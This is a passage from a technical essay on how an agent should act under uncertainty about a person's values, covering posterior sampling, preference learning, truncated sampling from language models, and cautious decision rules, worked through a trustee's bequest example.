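1. The agent draws two models independently from the posterior and finds the best policy for each.
2. It carries out both policies, producing two sequences of situations and actions.
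3. The person says which sequence they prefer.
4. The agent updates its beliefs about how the world works and about the reward for each action in each situation.

The update is difficult because one answer covers two whole sequences, and the person doesn't say which steps mattered. Novoseller and colleagues assume that a sequence's utility is the sum of the rewards along the way. They count how often each sequence included each pair of situation and action, take the difference between the counts, and use Bayesian linear regression to infer the rewards that would explain the person's answers. If both sequences included a step equally often, the difference is zero, and the agent learns nothing directly about that step from the answer.

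They prove that, with high probability, the sampled policies converge on the best one and expected regret approaches a rate of S × √(2 × A × T × log A). This regret counts the losses from both policies in each round. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring one sequence rises linearly with its advantage in utility. The rate holds only in the limit because the agent is also learning how the world works.

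Novoseller and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method that explored by taking random actions, and it came close to a posterior sampler that received the numerical rewards. In one environment, a small reward was easy to find and a larger one was further away. Most versions of the method did better there when the simulated person sometimes gave a wrong answer than when the answers were almost perfect, because almost perfect answers made it harder for the agent to move on from the small reward. The simulated people answered according to a fixed utility function, so the tests do not show how well the method works for someone whose preferences don't follow one.

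Feng and Fu (2025) extend the theory in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. They prove a regret bound that grows with √T for a version of Thompson sampling that learns the long-run value of actions directly and can use a much wider range of functions. Their proof assumes that the true value function is among the candidates, and that the formula that turns a utility gap into a probability of preference is correct and rises at some minimum rate as the gap grows. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) show that, for common families of functions, the number of comparisons a learner needs to find the best action is of the same order as the number of numerical scores it would need. Learning from comparisons alone therefore need not be much slower, at least if the model of how people answer is right.

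### Do the conditions hold for values?

The trustee's client has died, and funding the reserve would not reveal whether she would have wanted it. Each result has the same probability under all four readings, so the posterior never changes. A trustee who distributed part of a larger bequest every year and sampled a reading each time would have an expected regret of 4.74 a year, compared with 3.6 for always funding medical research. After twenty years the totals would be about 95 and 72, and the gap would keep growing.

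Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, prove that in some problems with no fixed end, Thompson sampling's expected loss in future performance shrinks exponentially and the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1. The proof assumes that the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the truth, that the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses, and that there is no situation the agent can enter but not leave.

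All three conditions can fail for values. The list of hypotheses may omit what the person wants, and then the agent can only become more confident in a wrong account. A person may respond politely to every outing, so that her response is equally likely whether or not she loves nature. Some choices are also irreversible, whereas a bandit player who tries a bad arm loses only one round. If a single wrong draw leads the trustee to sell woodland for building, later evidence that the client loved it comes too late.

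Sampling also depends on a good posterior, because the agent explores in proportion to the uncertainty in it. Guo and colleagues observe that many Bayesian methods for sequential decisions rely on unrealistic assumptions and approximate calculations, which can misrepresent the remaining uncertainty. An agent that becomes confident too early will stop trying options it should still test.

### When the agent has to ask

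Evidence about values often comes from asking people, and Thompson sampling can be unable to do that. Jeon and Van Roy demonstrate this in what they call a bandit alignment problem. Each arm produces an outcome of 1 with its own unknown probability φ, and otherwise 0. For each arm, a number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much the human favours the outcome 1. An outcome of 1 is worth θ and an outcome of 0 is worth 1 − θ, so the arm's average value is

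φ × θ + (1 − φ) × (1 − θ)

The agent sees the outcomes but never the rewards. To learn about θ, it has to ask the human about an arm, which gives a yes or no answer and a reward of −1. All values of φ and θ are initially unknown, with uniform priors.

In each round, a Thompson sampler draws a value for every φ and θ, then takes the action that would be best if those values were correct. Asking a question is never that action, because the agent would have nothing to learn if the values were correct, and a question is worth −1 while every arm is worth at least 0. The agent therefore never asks, however long it operates, and learns nothing about θ.

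Without any answers, every arm has an expected value of 0.5, even after the agent has learned exactly how often the arm produces a 1. With 16 arms, the best one is actually worth about 0.8 on average. The sampler therefore loses about 0.3 a round indefinitely, whichever arms it chooses, so its regret is linear. Jeon and Van Roy state that the sampler ends up choosing all the arms equally often, but this is true only with two arms. With more, it comes to favour arms with predictable outcomes, because their possible values cover a wider range.

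Simple schedules for asking fail too. An agent that asks at regular intervals forever keeps incurring losses from its questions. An agent that does all its exploring first and then stops may settle on the wrong arm and never correct the mistake. Jeon and Van Roy compare this second approach to the current practice among AI companies of collecting human feedback before releasing a model.

They recommend information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Van Roy had introduced in 2014. At each round, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

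(expected regret this round)² / (expected information gained this round)

Asking a question incurs a high immediate loss, but it can still have the lowest ratio if the answer is informative enough. As the agent learns, answers become less informative and it asks questions less often. It may still randomise, but it never needs to mix more than two actions at a time.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that this method's regret over T rounds is at most √(33 × ln(4T)) × K^(3/4) × T^(3/4), where K is the number of actions, including questions. This bound is sublinear but large. With 16 arms and 16 possible questions, it guarantees an average loss below 1 per round only after more than ten billion rounds. The simulations are better evidence for realistic periods. Over 10 random problems with 16 arms, the regret grew roughly with √T. Two agents that explored first, for 3,200 and 16,000 rounds, had linear regret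 and often failed to find the best arm.

The failure of Thompson sampling depends on asking being a separate action that carries a penalty. Novoseller and colleagues' agent avoids it because it receives a comparison after every pair of sequences, without having to choose to ask. A carer who can see whether the client enjoyed the day is in a similar position. A software assistant that has to interrupt its user to learn anything is closer to the bandit alignment problem, and needs some way to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

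### Drawing again or keeping the first draw

Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each decision, which suits independent choices, like weekly outings, but suits long projects badly. If the trustee pays out the bequest in yearly instalments and draws a reading each year, the probability that every instalment has gone to the same cause is 0.42 after two years, 0.4³ + 0.5³ + 0.1³ = 0.19 after three, and about 0.04 after five.

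Suppose that a cause needs three consecutive years of funding to be worth anything. If the trustee redraws every year, the expected utility over three years is 0.4³ × 4.8 + 0.5³ × 5.4 + 0.1³ × 6.4, or about 0.99, because the trustee usually abandons the project. Drawing once and keeping to the result has an expected utility of 5.26, and choosing medical research at the start still has 6.4.

An agent moving through a series of situations faces the same problem. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each end, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. An agent that redraws before every step wanders at random and takes 25 steps on average to reach one end or the other, while an agent that keeps its first draw takes five. This is a good reason to keep one draw for a whole episode, as Osband's method does.

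Committing to a sampled hypothesis for a whole episode slows learning. Osband's regret bound is proportional to episode length, so for the same total number of steps, doubling the length doubles the bound. Actual regret may not double, because the bound is only an upper limit, but longer episodes do give the agent fewer chances to use what it has learned.

In the weekly outings, for example, a carer who drew once and kept the result forever would have a 0.24 probability of choosing the museum although the client loves nature, and would then never learn of the mistake. There is also a 0.24 probability of choosing the reserve although she doesn't love nature. Evidence of this mistake would build up each week, but the carer would not act on it. With a single draw, the expected loss stays at 0.144 a week, whereas redrawing each week reduces it to about 0.09 by the fourth week. A carer could compromise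 by keeping each draw for a month, or until new evidence has moved the posterior substantially.

The trustee expects no new evidence, so keeping the first draw gives up no chance to learn. Keeping it also makes one trustee's decisions consistent over time, but two trustees who each drew once from the same posterior would still have a 58 per cent chance of funding different causes.

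## What changes when unlikely hypotheses are cut before sampling?

A trustee who samples a reading of the client's letters will act on h4, the least probable one, in one draw out of ten. Truncated sampling prevents this. The trustee drops the less probable hypotheses, divides the probabilities of the rest by their total so that they again add up to one, and then draws. There are three common ways to decide where to cut:

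- Keep the k most probable hypotheses.
- Starting from the most probable hypothesis, keep the smallest set whose total probability is at least p.
- Keep every hypothesis whose probability is at least a fraction r of the highest one.

In the bequest, all three can produce the same sets:

| Number kept | Total mass | Ratio | Readings kept | Museum | Reserve | Medical research | Expected utility | Chance that two draws agree |
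|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | p = 0.3 | r = 0.8 | h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.80 | 1 |
| k = 2 | p = 0.6 | r = 0.6 | h1, h2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 5.06 | 0.51 |
| k = 3 | p = 0.8 | r = 0.4 | h1, h2, h3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 5.13 | 0.51 |
| k = 4 | p = 1 | r = 0 | all four | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.26 | 0.42 |

Keeping only the most probable hypothesis (k = 1) is the MAP rule, and keeping all of them is full posterior sampling. Cutting makes the trustee more decisive, though two draws at k = 2 or k = 3 still disagree almost half the time. The expected utilities use the original posterior, because dropping h4 doesn't make it less likely to be true.

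### When a cut helps

Here every cut lowers expected utility, because medical research, the option h4 favours, also does well under h1 and h2. Drawing h4 therefore happens to lead to a good choice.

Now suppose that the medical research involves animal experiments that would have appalled the client under h1, h2 and h3, so that funding it is worth −50 under each. It is still worth 10 under h4, so a trustee who draws h4 funds it. The expected utility of funding medical research is now −44, and that of full sampling falls to 0.22. Sampling with k = 3 never selects medical research, so its expected utility stays at 5.13.

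A short calculation covers both cases. Let e be the total probability of the dropped hypotheses. Full sampling draws a kept hypothesis with probability 1 − e and a dropped one with probability e, so

EU(full) = (1 − e) × EU(kept) + e × EU(dropped)

where EU(kept) is the expected utility of truncated sampling and EU(dropped) is what the trustee would get by drawing only from the dropped hypotheses. Rearranging gives

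EU(kept) − EU(full) = e × [EU(kept) − EU(dropped)]

Cutting unlikely hypotheses therefore helps when the options they favour have a lower expected utility than the options favoured by the remaining hypotheses. If medical research had the same utility under h1, h2 and h3, dropping h4 would help whenever that utility was below about 4.6.

The same equation limits how much a cut can matter. EU(kept) and EU(dropped) are both weighted averages of the options' expected utilities, so the gap between them can't exceed the range from the worst option to the best. Cutting probability mass e therefore changes expected utility by at most e times that range. In the original bequest the range is 6.4 − 4.8 = 1.6, so dropping h4 can change expected utility by at most 0.16, and the actual change is 0.13. With the animal experiments the range is 49.4, the limit is 4.94 and the actual change is 4.91.

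The bound is reassuring only when every option is tolerable on average, and it assumes that the posterior is right. If h4 is true, a trustee who has dropped it gives the client 0, because the museum and the reserve are both worth 0 under h4. Full sampling would give her an average of 1.

A cut does not match the expected-utility rule in either case. That rule would give 6.4 in the original bequest and 5.4 with the animal experiments, where it would switch to the reserve.

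### Hypotheses near the line

A cut can treat two hypotheses very differently even when their probabilities are nearly equal. If h1 stays at 0.4 and h2 at 0.3, while h3 has 0.151 and h4 has 0.149, a trustee using k = 3 drops h4, and medical research has no chance of being chosen. If the probabilities of h3 and h4 are swapped, the trustee drops h3 instead. Medical research then has a chance of about 18 per cent, and the reserve's chance falls from 53 to 35 per cent. Under full sampling, the same swap would change each chance by only 0.2 percentage points.

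The result again depends on how the trustee lists the hypotheses. With k = 2, the museum is the most likely choice, at 57 per cent. If h1 is split into versions with probabilities 0.21 and 0.19, the top two hypotheses are h2 and the larger version of h1, and the reserve becomes the most likely choice, at 59 per cent. Splitting h1 can also change which hypotheses survive a ratio cut. With r = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.12 and h4 is excluded. After the split, the highest probability is 0.3, so the cutoff drops to 0.09 and h4 is back in the draw, although nobody has learned anything about it. The trustee could instead add up the probabilities by favoured option before cutting. Splitting h1 would then have no effect, but the rule would still be sensitive to splits of the options, as the most-probably-best rule is.

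On a continuous scale, the counterpart of the mass cut is the highest posterior density region, the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. Kinjo mentions it as a way to offer someone a varied set of answers instead of one. Like the peak of the density, the region's boundary depends on the scale of measurement, so two analysts with the same beliefs can drop different hypotheses if they use different scales.

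If the decision maker is still learning, a cut can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose the carer gives a 0.4 probability to the hypothesis that the client loves nature. One visit to the reserve that she doesn't enjoy lowers this to 0.087, though even a client who loves nature has a one-in-ten chance of a bad first visit. A carer who keeps the smallest set of hypotheses with 90 per cent of the probability would then drop the nature hypothesis, choose the museum every week and never get the evidence to bring it back. Under full sampling, the carer would try the reserve again within about three months on average.

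### Where the technique comes from

Truncated sampling is standard in text generation. A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) drew from only the ten most likely candidates, a method known as top-k sampling. According to the paper, unrestricted draws can introduce very unlikely words, and the model continues badly from them because its training included no such mistakes.

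A fixed k suits some contexts better than others because, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, sometimes dozens of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one or two are. A small k makes the text bland when many words are reasonable, while a large k lets in unsuitable words when few are, and rescaling increases their probabilities. They proposed the mass cut, called nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps more words when the probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. In their tests with the language model GPT-2, searching for the most probable text led to endless repetition, while drawing from the whole distribution led to gibberish. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together given too much weight.

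*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that trained models give unlikely tokens too much weight because of the training penalty, which grows without limit as the probability assigned to a word that does occur approaches zero. The model therefore learns to give every word a little probability. The paper treats the model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the second. Truncation can fail by removing good words or keeping bad ones. A cut that keeps the most probable words up to a fixed total probability can remove good words even when they are fairly probable. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a cut at 0.95 removes "was" as well as the nonsense.

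Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a high enough threshold removes every word whose true probability is zero. Suppose that the model's probability for each word is at least exp(−δ) times the true value. Because probabilities add up to one, this limit on how much the model underestimates some words also limits how much it overestimates others. The excess is at most 1 − exp(−δ), or about 0.049 when δ = 0.05, so any word the model puts above that level must have a true probability above zero. The threshold also removes valid words that fall below it.

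The evidence for the ratio cut, known as min-p, is the most disputed. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper and claimed that it produced better and more varied text than other methods, especially at high temperature. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 would raise h4's probability from 0.10 to 0.16, and a temperature of 0.5 would lower it to 0.03.

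Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the original paper had left out the human ratings of plain sampling, a third of all ratings collected. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of 12 comparisons between min-p and another method remained statistically significant. They also tested nine model families and sizes on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures, giving each method the same number of settings to try. Min-p did about as well as the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it scored higher for 2 of 12 models. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

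La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, suggests that truncation's large benefits come from correcting a distribution that has already degraded, which fits both sides' results. He tested 13 open models on two sets of questions with checkable answers. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six fragile models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the harder set, mostly because their answers ran on to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. In the fragile models with a full comparison, every form of truncation improved accuracy at 1.3. In the six robust models with a full comparison, no form of truncation gained more than 3.3 points over plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, the range of most default settings. With only 50 questions per set, the data can't exclude gains of up to 9 points, so they are weak evidence that truncation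 is useless but better evidence for La Rosa's explanation.

### Which reasons carry over to values?

No published study appears to compare truncated with full sampling on a posterior over values. The case for truncation rests on an analogy with text generation, which holds only in part.

One reason to truncate sampling in text generation is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being nonsense, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of containing some, which can then affect the tokens that follow. The trustee draws only once, so a reading with a probability of 1 per cent remains a 1 per cent risk. An agent that draws a new value hypothesis at every step accumulates risk much as a text generator does. In ten draws it has a 65 per cent chance of acting on h4 at least once, and some of those acts may be impossible to undo. Keeping the first draw for the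 whole project would reduce the risk to 10 per cent without excluding any hypothesis.

The argument about hedging also applies when the low probabilities come from the method of inference. The Boltzmann likelihood never gives any choice a probability of zero, so reward functions that flatly contradict the evidence keep some probability, just as implausible words do. How much they keep depends on β. If the trustee found the old cheque to the reserve, set β at 0.2 and then dropped h1, the trustee would in effect be deciding that β was too low, and changing β would be more transparent. The argument doesn't apply to the trustee's 0.1 for h4 in the original table, because that number is a considered judgement that the reading has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

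People often choose words that language models give a low probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked which words in 5,261 human-written texts five open models could have produced under various cuts. A mass cut at 0.9 kept 92 per cent of the models' probability on average and excluded 8.8 per cent of the tokens people had used. Keeping only the top 10 tokens excluded about 18 per cent. Across the methods, the share of human choices excluded closely matched the share of probability cut. By the same reasoning, a trustee with well-calibrated probabilities who always cuts the least probable readings, up to a tenth of the total probability, will rule out the true reading for about one client in ten.

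That match is only in the total probability of unlikely words, so a model may still spread the right total over the wrong ones. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show the models to be well calibrated. A trustee might likewise be right that there is a 10 per cent chance of something unexpected in the client's values, but wrong to expect a love of medical research. Dropping h4 doesn't correct that mistake, because the unexpected values are not on the list.

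Text generators sample because always choosing the most probable word makes dull text, and truncation gives up some variety to keep the text sensible. A trustee with one bequest doesn't need variety. If the trustee worries that sampling an unlikely hypothesis could lead to something dreadful, comparing the options' expected utilities addresses that directly, provided that the hypotheses share a common scale. Truncation is more attractive when they don't, because the trustee can rank hypotheses by probability without comparing their units. But without a common scale, the trustee also can't calculate whether truncation helps.

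Lowering the temperature instead makes unlikely hypotheses less likely to be chosen without excluding any. At a temperature of 0.5, the trustee would fund the museum with probability 0.53, the reserve with 0.43 and medical research with 0.03. Expected utility would be 5.11 in the original bequest and 3.43 with the animal experiments, compared with 0.22 for full sampling. Splitting h1 would still change the odds. Keeping every hypothesis matters more when the probabilities are shares of a population, because a cut excludes the smallest groups altogether.

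### Cutting first, then acting cautiously

Some researchers truncate a posterior and then do something other than sample from what is left. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an agent that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It has a posterior over models of the demonstrator, ranks them from most to least probable, and keeps the nth model if

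P(h_n) ≥ α × [sum of P(h_m) over every model ranked n or higher]

In the bequest, these shares are 1 for h1, 0.43 for h2, 0.22 for h3 and 0.10 for h4, so an α of 0.15 would keep the first three.

The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one kept model assigns 0.6 to the museum and 0.4 to the reserve, and another assigns 0.5 to each. The agent chooses the museum with probability 0.5 and the reserve with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.1. If every action had probability zero under at least one kept model, the agent would always ask.

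Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. The proof requires the true model to be on the list, which they concede is often unrealistic, and α to be well below w, although nobody knows w. In a simulation, an imitator with about half a million possible models chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of its recommendations, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, but not that it ever stops. They bound the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, and the bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

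*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same cut to theories about the world, including theories about what counts as harm. Before an agent acts, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's figure.

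This guardrail becomes more cautious as it keeps more hypotheses, because each one can rule out an action, whereas a text generator drops unlikely options to behave more sensibly. Suppose the trustee counts any utility below 2 as harm. With α at 0.3, only h1 and h2 remain, and the guardrail allows medical research and the mixed fund. With α at 0.15, h3 also remains, and the guardrail allows only the mixed fund because medical research has a utility of 1 under h3. The guarantee also requires a much lighter cut than a text generator would use. If the true reading had a prior probability of 0.1, keeping it with 95 per cent confidence would require an α of 0.005 or less, and the trustee would drop none of the four hypotheses.

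Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent chose arms to get high rewards, and it started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the pattern that determined them. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over the whole posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the truncated version. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem that some simple theory may fit all the evidence and still class harmless actions as harmful. Under this rule, a single such theory is enough to stop the agent.

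### Ignoring very small probabilities

Philosophers have debated a milder cut, which ignores only very small probabilities, as a way to keep maximising expected utility while avoiding the fanaticism that extreme stakes can cause. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such a man gives it no thought.

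Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that for every decision, there is some probability small enough that a rational person need not consider less probable outcomes. He compares this to the tolerance that any practical task allows, since nobody can demand infinite precision from a carpenter. Bradley Monton goes further, arguing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat such probabilities as zero however large the stakes. Otherwise, he argues, a person could give up everything she has for a tiny chance of a vast prize and almost certainly end her only life in poverty.

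The choice of threshold can change the decision. The stray remark gave a probability of 0.1 per cent to a fifth reading, on which the museum is worth 10,000. That probability is above Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, so the trustee would keep the reading and still give the money to the museum. If the probability were just below the threshold, ignoring the reading would make no difference, because it would add less than 1 to the museum's 4.8 and medical research would win anyway. Buffon's threshold would change the decision only if the stakes were higher. A threshold of 1 per cent would exclude the fifth reading, but it would also exclude every reading on a list of 200 with a probability of 0.5 per cent each.

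Discounting therefore has the same problem with splitting as the other cuts. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined one possible fix, which is to sort an option's possible results from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end. The museum's 10,000 will then fall in the ignored share however many versions the trustee splits the fifth reading into.

Small risks also add up. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip will never wear a seatbelt, but over 40,000 trips her total risk is about 4 per cent. To take that into account, she has to treat all her trips as one decision, and it isn't obvious which decisions to group together.

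In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), Kosonen objects that people who discount small probabilities make inconsistent choices over time. Suppose someone ignores chances below 1 per cent and owns a lottery ticket that wins a great prize if it gets through a one-in-four draw and then a one-in-50 draw. Its overall chance is one in 200, so she thinks it is worthless and would sell it for a penny. If the ticket gets through the first draw, its chance rises to 2 per cent, and she would pay a good deal to buy it back. Kosonen argues that a trader can exploit such reversals, and that this undermines the case for discounting.

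Even a defender of discounting would have trouble using it to justify the cuts in the bequest. Buffon's threshold is one in 10,000, and the trustee gives h4 one chance in ten, which is a thousand times higher. The reasons for ignoring a one-in-10,000 chance are that a sensible person gives it no thought and that nobody can attend to everything. Neither reason applies to h4, because the trustee has already considered that reading of the letters and thinks it has a substantially larger chance of being right.

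## Which rules protect against a badly wrong choice?

A trustee who funds medical research accepts a one-in-five chance (the probability of h3) that the client gets 1 out of a possible 10. The expected-utility rule weights that result only by its probability. Cautious rules give bad results extra weight, but they differ in how they define a bad result and in whether its probability matters.

### Maximin, minimax regret and CVaR

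Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest utility is highest:

choose the a with the largest [minimum over h of u_h(a)]

Minimax regret applies the same caution to regret:

choose the a with the smallest [maximum over h of (highest utility available under h − u_h(a))]

Neither rule uses the probabilities. In the bequest, regret is always 10 minus utility, so both rules select the mixed fund, which has the highest minimum utility (5) and the lowest maximum regret (also 5).

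Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the hypotheses have different zeros. If the trustee adds 10 to every utility under h3, the client's preferences under h3 stay the same, but the lowest utility of medical research rises from 1 to 7 and maximin now selects it. The regrets don't change. Maximin therefore requires the hypotheses to share a zero and a unit, while minimax regret requires only a shared unit.

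Minimax regret has a different weakness: adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a new museum, worth 16 under h1 and −10 under the other readings. The mixed fund's regret under h1 rises to 11, so the rule now selects medical research, which has a maximum regret of 9.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does use the probabilities. It is an option's average utility over the worst share q of the posterior, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest CVaR:

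| Option | Worst 20% | Worst 50% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% | Whole posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: museum | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| B: nature reserve | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| C: medical research | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| D: mixed fund | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Among these four options, the mixed fund has the highest CVaR when the share is below 60 per cent, ties with medical research at 60 per cent, and falls behind it above that. CVaR is the same as maximin when the share is very small, and the same as expected utility when the share is the whole posterior.

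The worst half for medical research consists of h3, with probability 0.2, and 0.3 of the 0.4 that belongs to h1. A general formula handles such divided hypotheses:

CVaR_q(a) = maximum over σ of [σ − (1/q) × (sum over h of P(h | e) × max(0, σ − u_h(a)))]

For medical research with q = 0.5, the maximum is 7 − 2 × 0.2 × 6 = 4.6, at σ = 7.

An older measure, value at risk, is just the utility at the boundary of the worst share. At 25 per cent, the value at risk of medical research is 7, and it would still be 7 if h3 made the research worth −1,000. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives this insensitivity to rare disasters as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another is that finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general, whereas standard software can quickly solve the corresponding problems for CVaR.

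### When caution justifies a lottery

No lottery over the four options does better than the mixed fund on either worst-case standard. If h1, h3 and h4 have probabilities 4/13, 6/13 and 3/13, the museum, the reserve and medical research each have an expected utility of 4.92, and the mixed fund has 5. Any lottery over the four therefore averages at most 5, so it must give 5 or less under at least one reading.

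If the mixed fund is withdrawn, medical research is the best single option, with a maximum regret of 9. A lottery can reduce that figure considerably. The table shows the expected regret under each reading before the draw.

| Rule | Museum | Reserve | Medical research | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 6.40 |
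| Posterior sampling | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.26 |
| Minimax-regret lottery | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 5.08 | 2.06 | 5.08 | 5.08 | 5.83 |

The lottery works because the three options do badly under different readings. Its weights make the regret equal under h1, h3 and h4, so moving weight to any option would raise the regret under at least one of them. These weights don't depend on the posterior. If the probability of h1 rose to 0.9, posterior sampling would choose the museum nine times out of ten, but the minimax-regret lottery would still choose it with probability 0.11. Posterior sampling offers no protection here, since it funds medical research in only one draw out of ten and its regret under h4 is 9.

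This is consistent with the proof that a lottery can't have a higher expected utility than the best single option, because the cautious lottery lowers the maximum regret but also lowers expected utility by 0.57.

That benefit exists only before the draw. Once the draw has selected the museum, the museum's maximum regret is 10, and a trustee who applies the same rule again will want to redraw. The case for the lottery is therefore stronger for someone judging the procedure than for someone judging the final choice. It is also stronger for repeated decisions, where the average comes about in practice, as when a company repairs a random half of its machines and pays for half the repairs.

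### Inferring what the designer left out

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied worst-case planning to a robot whose designer had overlooked a hazard. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

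Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The training maps contain no lava, so possible true rewards that differ only in how they value lava explain Alice's choice equally well, and all of them remain in the posterior. One of the paper's two approximations treats the written reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more the robot trusts her skill as a designer, the larger β is.

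*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this kind of doubt "specification uncertainty". People could specify their own preferences given enough time, but with almost no time they don't know which specification is right.

The robot then draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared finding the single worst reward function for the whole route with finding the worst one separately at each step. The second method is more pessimistic, because there may be no single reward function that bad at every step. It worked substantially better in their preliminary tests. They suggest this is because, with a limited number of samples, some sample is likely to penalise lava heavily, but one sample is less likely to capture the worst case for every type of ground.

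In the main experiment, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In two of the four versions, the robot had a sensor feature for each type of ground. In the harder two, it saw only 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the ground, and Alice had never built a lava detector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and report that their cautious robot avoided it much more reliably than the literal one. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to meet at least one lava square that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The cautious robot inferred rewards from behaviour planned on the labelled map, and the labelling made it harder to work out which rewards were uncertain.

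The experiment doesn't separate the effect of inferring a posterior from the effect of planning for the worst case. It compared the literal robot with robots that did both, and it had no robot that planned for the posterior mean. The argument for caution is still clear, since averaging reward functions that favor lava with ones that penalize it can make lava close to neutral. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

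### Balancing the average and the worst cases

Brown and colleagues wanted a rule between the average and the worst case. Theirs is to choose the policy that maximises

λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × CVaR

This rule is the expected-utility rule at λ = 1 and pure CVaR at λ = 0. If CVaR is computed over the worst 20 per cent of the bequest posterior, the trustee would choose medical research when λ is above about 0.74 and the mixed fund when λ is lower.

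In their first experiment, a machine ages through four stages, and at each stage its owner can repair it by replacing parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the chance of a very large loss grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set CVaR to the worst 1 per cent. At λ = 1 the best policy was never to repair. At λ = 0 it was to choose at random whether to repair in the second and third stages and always to repair in the fourth. Policies in between had slightly lower expected utility than never repairing but did much better in the worst cases. The random repairs are a cautious lottery of the kind described above. The worst 1 per cent of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so the worst-case results rest on little data.

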